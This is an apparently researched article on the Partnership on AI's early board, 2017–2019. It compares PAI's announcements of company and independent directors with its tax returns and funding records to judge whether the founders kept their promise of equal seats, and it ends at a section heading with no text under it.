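# The Partnership on AI's founding board, 2017–2019: company seats and independent directors

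## What the Partnership on AI is and what its founders promised

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that brings companies, universities, charities and advocacy groups together to work out good practice for artificial intelligence. Its full name is the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's London subsidiary DeepMind announced it on 28 September 2016. Apple joined four months later, and PAI now also counts it as a founder. More than 100 organisations belong to PAI today, according to *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society*, a grant page from the MacArthur Foundation, which is one of its funders. PAI calls these members Partners, and most have no seat on its governing board.

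Five competing companies set up PAI to advise on the ethics of AI, which they were all selling. It has no power to regulate anyone. The founders promised half the seats on its board to people from outside the companies. How much that promise mattered depends on who took the seats and what the board could do.

### What a nonprofit board does

PAI has 501(c)(3) status, which US tax law gives to charitable, educational and scientific bodies. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, as ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* notes in its index of nonprofit tax records. In exchange, the organisation may not pay profits to insiders and must file a public return, Form 990, every year. PAI did not have this status at its launch. Holdings' *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a profile from a data aggregator, dates the tax ruling to January 2018. It also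 gives 2018 as the year PAI was established, while Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives "late 2016". The aggregator most likely mistook the ruling date for the founding date.

Shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors, and if they dislike the results, they can vote the directors out or sell their shares. A nonprofit has no shares and therefore no owners. Its directors answer to the state attorney general and the tax authority, which rarely step in short of serious abuse, and are bound by the bylaws, the internal rules that set the board's size, seats, terms and voting. Some bylaws let members elect the directors, some let an outside body appoint them, and many let the sitting directors choose their successors. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the budget and can usually amend the bylaws. The choice of directors therefore matters more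 than it would in a company with active shareholders, because if a nonprofit's board favors one side, there may be nobody outside it with both the standing and the motive to correct it.

An older governance page from the Partnership on AI says its directors act "principally in fiduciary and oversight capacities". Fiduciary means that they hold the organisation's money and mission in trust. The page says they approve the overall research strategy and every membership application, but do not decide the content of particular projects. PAI's first website, which survives in Ciencia en Canoa's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a blog copy of the full text, gave the board a somewhat more hands-on role. The board would commission the conferences, projects and working groups, and an executive director's staff would carry them out.

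The early board had two kinds of director. Company directors represented the founding companies, and each seat stayed with the company when its representative left. Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* describes such representatives as holding "term-limited appointments on behalf of their institutions". An independent director, as PAI used the term in 2017, was someone from outside the founding companies, such as a professor or an officer of a foundation or civil liberties group.

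Under US law, every director of a nonprofit owes it loyalty when doing its business, no matter who nominated them. Directors in PAI's company seats also drew salaries from firms whose products PAI might make recommendations about. The founders included independent directors on the board to address this conflict.

### The people who led the launch

The idea came from researchers inside the companies. Several of them had begun talking informally earlier in 2016, according to the Q&A on the first website. But IBM's Guruduth Banavar told NPR that the conversation had gone on informally "for many years", in a story that survives as WGBH's *Tech Giants Team Up to Tackle the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

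The companies announced the Partnership at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. The six people who led the new body all worked for the founding companies.

| Person | Employer | Position at the time | Role at the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Technical fellow; director of the Microsoft Research lab at Redmond | Interim co-chair; company seat |
| Mustafa Suleyman | DeepMind (Google) | Co-founder and head of applied AI | Interim co-chair; company seat for DeepMind/Google |
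| Francesca Rossi | IBM | Research scientist; also professor at the University of Padova | Company seat |
| Yann LeCun | Facebook | Director of AI research; also part-time professor at New York University | Company seat |
| Ralf Herbrich | Amazon | Director of machine learning | Company seat |
| Greg Corrado | Google | Senior research scientist; co-founder of the Google Brain team | Among the leaders, without a board seat |

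Lists of the founders differ on whether to include Corrado. Conn (2016), in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, included him among the leaders the day after the launch, and the first website carried his biography. But he was not among the five board representatives named on that website. Google and DeepMind counted as one founder with one seat, which DeepMind held at the launch. PAI later described the seat as rotating between the two each year, and by January 2017 Corrado held it.

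The biographies on the website also show how small the founders' professional circle was. Horvitz had been president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Rossi had served on its executive council and was co-chairing its committee on AI and ethics. AAAI was also the first organisation the founders named as a possible outside participant. Such ties are ordinary, since a great many senior AI researchers have been involved in AAAI, but they meant that someone from outside the companies could still belong to the founders' circle.

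### The promises

The founders made their commitments in a press release, which AmCham Norway's *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices* reproduces. The commitments are all in the future tense; for example, the companies "will create" a nonprofit.

The central commitment was "equal representation of corporate and non-corporate members on the board". According to the website, each of the five founding companies would have one seat, and an equal number would go to people from outside the companies. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, accordingly reported a planned board of ten.

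With equal seats, neither the five company directors nor the five outsiders can pass a motion against the other group's united opposition, provided every director has one vote and attends. If the two groups opposed each other, the board would deadlock and existing arrangements would stand. Much would then depend on whether the chair had a casting vote, how many directors made a quorum, how long each side's members served and, above all, who chose the outsiders. The press release and the website give none of these details. Academics, nonprofits and policy specialists "will be invited" to join the board, with no indication of who will invite them.

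The founders also divided the two sides slightly differently each time. The press release distinguished corporate members from non-corporate ones, and the website distinguished the founding companies from "non-company representatives". PAI's later account of its bylaws distinguished for-profit companies from not-for-profit organisations. A university professor would fall on the non-company side under all three. An executive from a company that was not a founder would count as corporate under the press release and as for-profit under the bylaws, but would fit neither of the website's categories.

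The founders also made a broader and looser promise to "share leadership with independent third-parties", among whom the press release listed academics, user group advocates and "industry domain experts". Read strictly, this allowed the companies to keep the promise partly by appointing people from other companies, since industry experts may well work in industry. Only the promise of equal seats ruled out a board with a business majority.

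Each founder also promised to contribute money and research resources. Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* reported that the money would be an undisclosed sum over multiple years. This affects the balance of the board, because a funder that can decline to renew its grant has influence beyond its seats. PAI later addressed this concern on its governance page, saying that its main corporate funding was general operating support without earmarks. That arrangement stops a company from paying for a particular finding, but it does less to address the possibility that a company will leave.

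The founders said that the new organisation "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". US law allows a 501(c)(3) to do a limited amount of lobbying, so they were offering more restraint than the law required, though only as an intention. Statt's *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI* reports that Horvitz told reporters PAI was still open to working with public agencies. PAI's first executive director, Terah Lyons, later took the same position, telling a congressional subcommittee that PAI was "not a lobbying organization" but did mean to be "a resource to policymakers" (Lyons 2018, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*). Tax law makes a similar distinction and generally does not treat balanced research as lobbying, even when legislators read it.

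PAI also promised on its website to make its actions public, including "much of its discussions, meetings, results, and guidance". The word "much" allowed it to hold some sessions in private.

Horvitz gave the most ambitious description of the plan. He told Xconomy that the founders were designing a "fiercely independent" nonprofit, with people from policy, law, science and society balancing the company directors on its board. Horvitz was a Microsoft employee and the interim co-chair, and the board had no independent directors at the time. His phrase is good evidence of what the founders wanted people to expect, but it doesn't show how the board behaved.

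### Doubts at the launch

The partnership drew criticism before it was announced. On 1 September 2016 the *New York Times* reported that the companies were working on a framework for a "self-policing organization", and that a main concern in the industry was that regulators would write rules for AI (Markoff, *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The story relied on four people who were not authorised to speak publicly. Two days later, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's blog, mathbabe, published an angry reply, *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (2016). The post objected that unnamed insiders at very powerful companies were deciding what counted as benefit and harm, and that the public had "no window" into how they thought about who gets harmed or how to measure it.

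The launch resolved some of the earlier doubts, because the insiders were now known and the founders had promised outsiders half the board, but new doubts followed. Parloff thought the project was at least partly an effort to defuse public fear of AI. Horvitz came close to agreeing when he told reporters that an "echo chamber of anxiety" about the technology had helped push the founders to act.

One of PAI's published principles opposed uses of AI that would violate human rights or international conventions, but Statt could not see how the group would compel a member to turn down, for instance, a defence contract. Klint Finley similarly wrote in *Wired*, as quoted on the blog A Future Worth Thinking About, that even if the members agreed on principles, they would have no way to ensure that anyone followed them.

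Suleyman told *Wired* that enforcement was not the objective. When reporters asked whether PAI meant to govern the field, he and Horvitz replied that it was in no way a regulator, and Suleyman said the members were there "to learn from one another" about what was and was not working. This is a fair answer to the charge of setting up a private regulator, but it is harder to reconcile with DeepMind's announcement of the same day, *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016), in which he wrote of building new models of "accountability". If PAI could not make a company do anything, any accountability had to come from publicity, from argument among the members, or from outsiders' votes on the board, and only the votes gave outsiders any formal power.

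Partnership on AI's *About Us* includes endorsements of the plan from Yoshua Bengio, Fei-Fei Li, Nick Bostrom and others. In his endorsement, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London called PAI a very welcome step because a few large corporations were the "powerhouses" of AI development. PAI chose which endorsements to print, so they are weak evidence of opinion in the field at large.

### Four months under company leadership

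The press release promised news of more participants "in the near future", and Banavar expected a specific plan within weeks. On 27 January 2017, almost four months after the launch, PAI added its first six independent directors and a representative from Apple, according to the announcement carried in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017). Until then, everyone in PAI's published leadership worked for a founding company.

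Two days after the launch, WGBH reported that AAAI "will also have a seat at the Partnership", which might seem to contradict the account above. But the press release mentioned only discussions with AAAI, and a seat at the Partnership need not mean a seat on its board. AAAI's president, Subbarao Kambhampati, did become a director, but only in January, with the others.

PAI's later accounts of its origins blur the gap between its founding by companies in 2016 and the addition of not-for-profit directors in 2017. Its older governance page says that a coalition of technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions established it, but the September 2016 press release names only companies as founders. PAI's FAQ is closer to the documents of the time, since it credits company researchers with the founding and says that the six not-for-profit directors "expanded the Partnership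 into a multi-stakeholder organization" in 2017. But it also lists Apple among the companies leading the work in late 2016, when reporters at the launch wrote that Apple was still in talks about joining.

The delay mattered somewhat in practice, because PAI had put its name, goals, principles and board formula on its website in autumn 2016, before any independent director had a vote on them. The companies' representatives were also the only board members in place to choose the first six outsiders. The launch documents do not record how they chose them or whether anyone from outside advised them. The full board first met in San Francisco on 3 February 2017, according to The Sociable's *Partnership on AI holds 1st board meeting, research activities to be announced* (2017).

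## Who held the seats, according to PAI's own announcements

PAI named its full board on 27 January 2017, a week before the first meeting, in a statement that MacDailyNews reprinted. Of the twelve members, whom PAI then called trustees, six represented the founding companies and six were independents. PAI promised that all of them would "share equal voting rights". By 2021, three of the original company trustees and three of the original independents had left. Amazon, Apple and Facebook had replaced theirs with colleagues, but the three departed independents' institutions no longer had anyone on the board.

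PAI announced the board changes in separate posts. A post of 7 November 2018 names the new representatives of Apple and Facebook. *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* (2019), published on 23 May, names two new independent directors. *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* (2020), published in February, covers Amazon and DeepMind.

Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, an undated roster, lists PAI as the employer of one director, Rebecca Finlay. She was due to become acting executive director when Terah Lyons left on 31 January 2021, according to Partnership on AI's *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (2020). The roster also uses the company name Facebook, which was dropped in October 2021, so it most likely dates from 2021.

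| Seat | Holder | Employer | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ralf Herbrich | Amazon | On the January 2017 list; PAI named his successor on 26 February 2020 | MacDailyNews; Partnership on AI, 2020 post |
| Apple | Tom Gruber | Apple | On the January 2017 list; PAI named his successor on 7 November 2018 | MacDailyNews; Partnership on AI, 2018 post |
| Apple | Jerremy Holland | Apple | Announced 7 November 2018; still there in 2021 | Partnership on AI, 2018 post; Partnership on AI, roster |
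| Facebook | Yann LeCun | Facebook | On the January 2017 list; PAI named his successor on 7 November 2018 | MacDailyNews; Partnership on AI, 2018 post |
| Facebook | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Facebook | Announced 7 November 2018; still there in 2021 | Partnership on AI, 2018 post; Partnership on AI, roster |
| Google/DeepMind | Greg Corrado | Google | On the January 2017 list and the 2021 roster | MacDailyNews; Partnership on AI, roster |
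| Google/DeepMind | Mustafa Suleyman | DeepMind | Not on the January 2017 list; PAI named his successor on 26 February 2020 | Partnership on AI, 2020 post |
| IBM | Francesca Rossi | IBM | On the January 2017 list; still there in 2021 | MacDailyNews; Partnership on AI, roster |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | On the January 2017 list; still there in 2021 | MacDailyNews; Partnership on AI, roster |
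| Independent | Dario Amodei | OpenAI | On the January 2017 list; gone by 2021 | MacDailyNews; Partnership on AI, roster |
| Independent | Subbarao Kambhampati | Arizona State University; also president of AAAI | On the January 2017 list; gone by 2021 | MacDailyNews; Partnership on AI, roster |
| Independent | Deirdre Mulligan | University of California, Berkeley | On the January 2017 list; gone by 2021 | MacDailyNews; Partnership on AI, roster |
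| Independent | Carol Rose | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) | On the January 2017 list; still there in 2021 | MacDailyNews; Partnership on AI, roster |
| Independent | Eric Sears | MacArthur Foundation | On the January 2017 list; still there in 2021 | MacDailyNews; Partnership on AI, roster |
| Independent | Jason Furman | Peterson Institute; later Harvard Kennedy School | On the January 2017 list; still there in 2021 | MacDailyNews; Partnership on AI, roster |
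| Independent | Angela Glover Blackwell | PolicyLink | Announced 23 May 2019; still there in 2021 | Partnership on AI, 2019 post; Partnership on AI, roster |
| Independent | Ayanna Howard | Georgia Tech; later Ohio State University | Announced 23 May 2019; still there in 2021 | Partnership on AI, 2019 post; Partnership on AI, roster |

These are the dates of PAI's posts, so a director may have started or stopped earlier. The date of the Apple and Facebook post is secure because it appears both on the post and in PAI's list of press releases. That list begins in May 2017, so it lacks the January statement. Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017) reported the same six company representatives that week, with their job titles, so the names do not depend on one reprint.

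All six did technical work, and none was a chief executive, a lawyer or a lobbyist. Five had been among the leaders at the launch. Gruber, the newcomer, led advanced development for Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and had co-founded the company behind it, as Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) noted. Their technical background probably made the board's discussion of AI better informed, though a research director cannot always commit an employer to change what it sells.

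### One seat for Google and DeepMind

The January list names only Corrado beside "Google/DeepMind", although Suleyman had co-chaired the launch with Horvitz, as Conn reported. PAI gave no reason at the time, but it later wrote in *Transparency and Governance* that Google and DeepMind "share a Board seat that rotates year over year", which would explain Suleyman's absence.

If Corrado and Suleyman took turns in one seat, and each seat had one vote, the companies had six votes at any one time, the same number as the independents. Counting the two men separately gives seven company directors and a business majority. In its posts, PAI consistently counted Google and DeepMind together, and in November 2018 it still listed "Google/DeepMind" as one of six founding companies.

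The arrangement caused confusion. On the day that PAI named Corrado, SiliconANGLE's *Apple joins ethical AI research group as founding member* (2017) reported that DeepMind represented Alphabet, the parent company of both Google and DeepMind. Five months later, Kambhampati, who sat on the board with Corrado, also named "Google's Deep Mind" when he listed the member companies for an interviewer.

Who held the seat in which year is less clear. If the two companies swapped every January from 2017, Google had it in 2017 and 2019, and DeepMind in 2018 and 2020. DeepMind's Thore Graepel joined in February 2020, which fits that pattern. However, PAI wrote that he would "replace Mustafa Suleyman's DeepMind seat", which suggests Suleyman had kept his own seat until then. The rotation may have been looser than a yearly swap, or each company may have had a standing representative who voted only when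 its turn came.

The 2021 roster supports the idea of standing representatives, because it lists both Corrado and Graepel. On its own, it shows a company majority, with seven of the thirteen names from the companies. The two sides are equal only if Google and DeepMind count once and Finlay, who was running PAI by then, counts as a not-for-profit director. Both assumptions are reasonable, because PAI had described the Google and DeepMind seat as shared, and Finlay had joined the board from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

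### Where the independents came from

Horvitz told Nextgov that the board, then made up only of company representatives, chose the six independent directors for their expertise in civil rights, economics and open research.

Two of the six came from universities. Mulligan was at Berkeley, and Kambhampati was a professor of computer science at Arizona State. He was serving a two-year term as president of AAAI, according to Arizona State University's *Potential world-changing impacts of artificial intelligence raise promising possibilities and societal challenges* (2017). Furman was an economist at the Peterson Institute, a think tank, and had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers.

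Sears managed grants on civil liberties and new technology at the MacArthur Foundation, and had earlier worked for Human Rights First and Amnesty International, according to his board biography, Partnership on AI's *Eric Sears*. He therefore had experience in advocacy, but his employer funded advocacy groups and later PAI as well.

Rose, executive director of the ACLU of Massachusetts, was the only one of the six who worked for an advocacy group. She told Nextgov that she would leave if PAI turned out to be toothless. She was still on PAI's board in 2021, which suggests that she had not decided it was, or at least not firmly enough to resign.

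Amodei is the hardest director to classify. He worked at OpenAI, which was building AI itself but was then a nonprofit, funded by Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and others. He had previously done safety research at Google Brain, the team that Corrado had co-founded. He was independent in PAI's sense because no founding company employed him. But the equal-numbers rule sorts directors by the legal form of their employer, so it groups a nonprofit AI laboratory with the ACLU. Without Amodei, five directors came from outside the AI industry, one short of half the board.

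Six directors, half the board, are more safely described as coming from outside for-profit companies than as "civil society". In its broadest sense, "civil society" covers nearly everything outside government and business, including universities, foundations and scientific societies, but PAI tended to use the term more narrowly. On its governance page, PAI gave the first non-profit directors' backgrounds as "civil society organizations, academic institutions, and philanthropy", which separates professors and grant-makers from civil society. In that narrower sense, Rose clearly qualifies and Furman's think tank is debatable, while OpenAI does not fit any of the three descriptions. None of the six worked for a trade union or a consumer group.

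The independents did not share a common view either. Rose told Nextgov that developers' decisions were "not neutral choices" and that AI might perpetuate existing biases. Furman was worried about slow productivity growth. He thought the United States needed more AI and would get it only if people were comfortable with the technology. Kambhampati, in the Arizona State interview, found the gloomiest predictions too pessimistic, but he expected some professions to disappear and thought society at large, not just AI experts or industry, had to deal with the consequences. The independents' six equal votes could block the companies only if all six voted together, and on many questions there was no particular reason to expect that.

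The independents also differed in whether they represented an institution. Sears (2017), in *Understanding the Public Interest Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that he served as "a philanthropic representative at the Partnership's invitation and MacArthur's request". His role was similar to a company director's, except that PAI had invited him. When PAI named the six, their organisations had not yet formally joined. By May 2017 AAAI, the ACLU and OpenAI were Partners, according to a PAI post announcing 22 more members. The post did not list the MacArthur Foundation, Berkeley or the Peterson Institute among the existing Partners, so a director's employer did not have to be a member.

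### How the seats changed hands

The first replacements PAI announced were for company seats. On 7 November 2018, it wrote that Jerremy Holland "replaces Tom Gruber as Apple's PAI board representative" and that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela was replacing LeCun as Facebook's. Apple's seat moved from product development towards research, as Holland led the company's AI research group. Facebook's seat moved from a research scientist to an engineering director, as Candela had built the company's applied machine learning team. That team's software platform ran the AI in all of Facebook's products.

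PAI called the company appointments "term-limited" without giving the length of a term. Horvitz and Rossi, who had represented their companies since the launch in 2016, were still on the board in 2021, so either the limit was longer than four years, companies could renew their representatives, or PAI did not enforce the limit. Before 2020, PAI announced changes only to Apple's and Facebook's seats. In February 2020, it announced that Prem Natarajan, a vice president in Amazon's Alexa unit, would take Herbrich's former seat.

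On 23 May 2019 PAI announced two new independent directors, Angela Glover Blackwell and Ayanna Howard. Blackwell, a lawyer, had founded PolicyLink in 1999 to improve opportunities for low-income people and communities of colour through public policy. PolicyLink was already a Partner, and her appointment gave the board a second director from an advocacy organisation. Howard, a roboticist, chaired the School of Interactive Computing at Georgia Tech and was chief technology officer of Zyrobotics, a company she had founded to sell technology from her research. PAI presumably counted her as not-for-profit because it went by her university post rather than her company.

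PAI did not name anyone whom Blackwell or Howard replaced, or thank any departing director. But adding two independents to a full board of six company and six independent directors would have given the independents eight seats, and PAI announced no new company seats to match. If the equal-numbers rule held, at least two of the original independents had already left.

Amodei, Kambhampati and Mulligan were all off the roster by 2021, but the announcements give only a few clues about when they left. In April 2018 Lyons told Congress that the board included representatives of the ACLU, the MacArthur Foundation, OpenAI and AAAI. If her account was up to date, OpenAI and AAAI lost their places after that. She did not mention Berkeley, but she also left out Furman's institution, and he stayed, so the omission is not evidence that Mulligan had left. Three new directors, Blackwell, Howard and Finlay,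 joined in February 2020, matching the number who left.

Three of the six original company representatives and three of the six original independent directors left. Amazon, Apple and Facebook each kept a seat when their representatives left, but PAI replaced the directors from OpenAI, AAAI and Berkeley with people from PolicyLink, Georgia Tech and CIFAR.

Independent directors kept their seats when they changed jobs. Furman was at the Peterson Institute when he joined and at Harvard in 2021, and Howard moved from Georgia Tech to Ohio State. Apple would presumably have replaced Gruber on the board if he had left the company for a university.

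This gave the companies an advantage in continuity, even though the two groups had equal numbers of seats. A new company director could ask a predecessor at the same company what the board had argued about and what the company wanted from it, while a new independent director usually came from an institution with no history on the board. PAI's announcements also do not identify who picked Blackwell and Howard as independent directors.

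## What the tax filings show about the same board

PAI's tax returns help date the departures that its posts left out. On Form 990, a nonprofit must list all its current directors, paid or unpaid, including anyone who served at any point in the year under the IRS's definition of "current". A director who stepped down in March should still appear on that year's list. The nonprofit also reports, on a separate line, how many voting members its board had at the end of the year.

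ProPublica extracts the names, titles and pay from each return, but not employers or the tick-boxes that separate directors from officers and staff. The table compares PAI's first three returns, excluding paid staff. Affiliations come from PAI's announcements.

| Person | Seat | 2017 return | 2018 return | 2019 return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Francesca Rossi | IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
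| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Facebook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jerremy Holland | Apple | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ralf Herbrich | Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Google/DeepMind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thore Graepel | Google/DeepMind | No | No | Yes |
| Eric Sears | Independent | Vice chair | Vice chair | Vice chair |
| Jason Furman | Independent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carol Rose | Independent | Yes | Yes | No |
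| Dario Amodei | Independent | Yes | No | No |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | Independent | Yes | No | No |
| Deirdre Mulligan | Independent | Yes | No | No |
| Angela Glover Blackwell | Independent | No | No | Yes |
| Ayanna Howard | Independent | No | No | Yes |
| **Company directors** | | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| **Independent directors** | | 6 | 3 | 4 |

At face value, the promised balance lasted one year. But the lists contain mistakes, and some of them affect the count.

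### How far to trust the lists

The 2017 list does not match the board PAI announced in January 2017. It omits LeCun, Gruber and Corrado and includes Candela, Holland and Suleyman instead. PAI did not announce Candela and Holland until November 2018. They could have joined in 2017, but LeCun and Gruber would still belong on the list for the part of the year they served.

More likely, whoever prepared the 2017 return listed the board as it stood at the time of filing, so the list would describe the board at some point in 2018. The return was due in May 2018, and a routine extension would have moved the deadline to mid-November, about a week after PAI announced the two men. Suleyman's name also fits this explanation if 2018 was DeepMind's year in the shared seat.

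The 2019 list is similarly odd. It includes Graepel, whom PAI announced in February 2020, but omits both Herbrich and Prem Natarajan, who replaced Herbrich in Amazon's seat and was announced in the same post. A mistake by the preparer seems more likely than a vacancy lasting all year, though Amazon may have had no director for a while.

Rose's absence in 2019 is probably a mistake too. ProPublica's extracts include her in 2017, 2018 and every year from 2020 to 2023, and PAI never announced that she had left or come back. With Rose and an Amazon director restored, the 2019 board has six company directors and five independent directors.

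The next year's filing also calls for caution. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the copy of the 2020 return on PAI's website, lists five employees and no directors in the section for directors. ProPublica's extract for the same year lists eleven directors and divides the revenue differently, so there were evidently two versions of the return. The posted copy also contains two incompatible statements about how PAI reviewed it. One is "No review was or will be conducted"; the other is that management reviewed the form and the board members received a copy before filing.

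The extracts are therefore decent evidence that a person was on the board around the time of a return, but weaker evidence that someone was not, unless another source supports that conclusion.

### The three missing independents

Amodei, Kambhampati and Mulligan were also missing from PAI's 2021 roster, which supports the conclusion that they had left the board, but it is unclear when they left. If PAI followed the form's instructions, their absence from the 2018 list would mean that they had left by the end of 2017. However, Lyons still counted OpenAI and AAAI as represented in her April 2018 testimony. She also described the board as having "equal representation of for-profit and not-for-profit members", which does not match a board of six company directors and three independents.

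Both documents make sense if Amodei, Kambhampati and Mulligan left after Lyons's testimony and the 2018 return shows the board without them. Blackwell and Howard are not on that return, so its list probably predates 23 May 2019, when PAI announced them. This would put the departures of Amodei and Kambhampati between April 2018 and May 2019. If the 2017 list dates from autumn 2018, they left in the later part of that period. The case is weaker for Mulligan because Lyons did not mention Berkeley, but the same reading of the 2017 list would apply to her.

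For some time before May 2019, perhaps a few weeks or most of a year, the board probably had twice as many company directors as independent ones. When Blackwell and Howard joined, the gap narrowed to one seat. Rebecca Finlay, who joined in February 2020, would have closed it, but ProPublica's 2020 extract omits her and again shows six company directors and five independents. Her omission may be another error.

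Neither PAI's announcements nor its tax returns give a reason for the three departures. If Amodei had stayed, his seat would have become awkward to classify. Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) lists OpenAI among its for-profit Partners, alongside Amazon and Microsoft, so an OpenAI director could by then have counted as a company director under the equal-numbers rule. But the report came out in January 2020, well after Amodei had dropped off the lists, and it cannot show that this was why he left.

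### The treasurer and the secretary

The returns for 2017 and 2018 also list Verity Harding as board treasurer and Frank Torres as board secretary. In the 2019 extract, both titles are cut off after "Officer Of T". PAI did not name either of them in its announcements of directors.

ProPublica's extracts don't give employers for Harding or Torres. Harding co-led DeepMind's ethics research unit in this period, and Torres is most likely the Microsoft policy lawyer of that name. If so, three of the board's four officers, including Horvitz as chair, came from founding companies, and only Sears, the vice chair, was independent.

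The treasurer and secretary probably could not vote. A nonprofit's treasurer and secretary need not be directors, and the early returns list most of the others, but not these two, as "Director". If they had voted, the 2017 list would show eight company votes against six others, with two each for Microsoft and Google/DeepMind, which is the opposite of what PAI had promised. The tick-boxes on the full returns would settle this, but the extracts do not include them.

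Even without votes, the posts carried some influence, since a secretary normally keeps the minutes and a treasurer oversees the accounts. Neither Harding nor Torres appears in the 2020 extract. By 2023 the treasurer was Angela Kane and the secretary was William Covington. The previous year's return had listed both as board members, so PAI seems to have moved these jobs to directors at some point.

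### Two meanings of "independent"

On its posted 2020 return, the Partnership on AI (PAI) reported ten voting members and classed all ten as independent. In its 2017 announcement, PAI had used "independent" for directors from outside the companies. Six of the eleven directors in ProPublica's extract for 2020 worked for founding companies. If the ten voting members came from those eleven, at least five of them were company employees.

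The return is correct because Form 990 defines "independent" differently. Roughly, a voting member is independent if the nonprofit did not employ them or pay them more than $10,000 as a contractor, and if neither they nor their family had reportable business dealings with it. The test concerns money flowing from the nonprofit to the director. Under the form's instructions, a director does not lose independence merely by being a donor, however large the gift.

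Horvitz, a Microsoft employee, counts as independent of PAI under the tax definition. PAI paid him nothing, and neither his Microsoft salary nor Microsoft's donations to PAI would disqualify him. Finlay, a former research-charity executive, came from outside the companies, but she would fail the test from 2021, when PAI began paying her to run the organization.

The tax definition is useful for identifying directors who might enrich themselves at a charity's expense. There is little sign of that at PAI, whose returns for 2017 to 2019 show no pay for any of the directors in the table. But the definition does not measure independence from the technology industry, so the count of ten out of ten is not evidence that PAI kept its promise about the board.

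PAI's conflict-of-interest policy, as summarised in the 2020 return, has a similar focus. A director with a financial interest in a proposed transaction must disclose that interest and leave the room while the others discuss the transaction and vote. The policy would cover a contract between PAI and a director's own firm, but it may not cover a Facebook employee's vote on a research programme that might lead to recommendations about Facebook's products, since the summary mentions transactions and "arrangements" but not research.

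### Revenue, spending and reserves

PAI raised money much faster than it could spend it at first. The figures below come from ProPublica's extracts.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7.45 million | $0.83 million | $6.63 million |
| 2018 | $10.25 million | $2.99 million | $13.89 million |
| 2019 | $6.14 million | $7.25 million | $12.78 million |

Nearly all of the revenue came from contributions. In 2017 PAI had hardly any staff to spend it on, and Lyons, who joined late in the year, earned about $34,000. Spending more than doubled in 2019, when PAI added 21 staff, according to its annual report. That year it spent $1.1 million more than it took in.

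Over the three years, PAI raised $23.8 million and spent $11.1 million. At the end of 2019 it had about $10.7 million in cash, enough to cover nearly eighteen months at that year's spending rate. Donors had restricted only about 7 per cent of its net assets, which fits PAI's claim that its main corporate funding came without earmarks. A single company could not have closed PAI quickly by leaving, but a board that wanted PAI to keep growing would still have had reason to keep its funders happy.

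PAI's annual report gives different revenue figures from its tax returns: $7.25 million for 2017, $10.53 million for 2018 and a projected $8.14 million for 2019. The first two are within 3 per cent of the returns. The third is $2 million higher than the return, even though PAI published the report after the year had ended. The difference may come from which year a grant was counted in. PAI's 2020 return repeats the lower 2019 figure, so that figure is safer to use.

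### Who gave the money

The extracts for 2017 to 2019 give total contributions but no donors. US charities like PAI must report their large donors to the tax authority, but they can withhold the names from the public. One gift from those years is known because the MacArthur Foundation, which employed Sears, lists a two-year grant of $1 million to PAI in 2017. The independent directors therefore included an employee of a large funder too.

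The 2020 return reveals much more about donors, apparently by accident. Its federal list of contributors gives fourteen amounts without names, but the same file contains a second list, marked "California Copy", that names twenty donors and shows how much each gave, $7.52 million in all.

| Donors in 2020 | Amount | Share of the named total |
|---|---|---|
| Founding companies: Facebook ($1.10 million), Google ($0.77 million), DeepMind ($0.58 million), Amazon, IBM and Microsoft ($0.50 million each) | $3.95 million | 53% |
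| Nine other companies | $2.61 million | 35% |
| Five foundations, including MacArthur ($0.40 million) | $0.96 million | 13% |

These figures are from a year after the 2017–2019 period, and the founders' share may have been different earlier. If anything, they probably paid a larger share at the start, when PAI had fewer members. According to PAI's profile on the donation site Benevity, its original support came from multi-year grants from all six founding companies.

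Apple is not on the 2020 list, although Holland held its seat that year. The company may have paid in another year, or given too little to be listed. Either way, a founding company could evidently keep its board seat without making a large gift every year.

Some of the corporate money was earmarked. DeepMind paid for a PAI research fellowship on diversity and inclusion planned for 2020, according to the annual report. This earmark is fairly harmless, but it shows that a founding company could fund a particular piece of research while one of its employees sat on the board.

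The return also lists PAI's "public support" as 94.49 per cent, but this figure isn't evidence of a broad base of donors. The calculation should leave out most of what any single large donor gives, and PAI left out nothing. PAI also entered zero for contributions in 2017, 2018 and 2019, when it had raised almost $24 million.

The sizes of the gifts suggest that giving money was not enough to get a board seat. Adobe, Intel, PayPal, Samsung, Sony and a SoftBank company each gave $400,000 in 2020, only $100,000 less than IBM or Microsoft, but none of them had a director.

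## Who controlled the organisation, and how the rules changed

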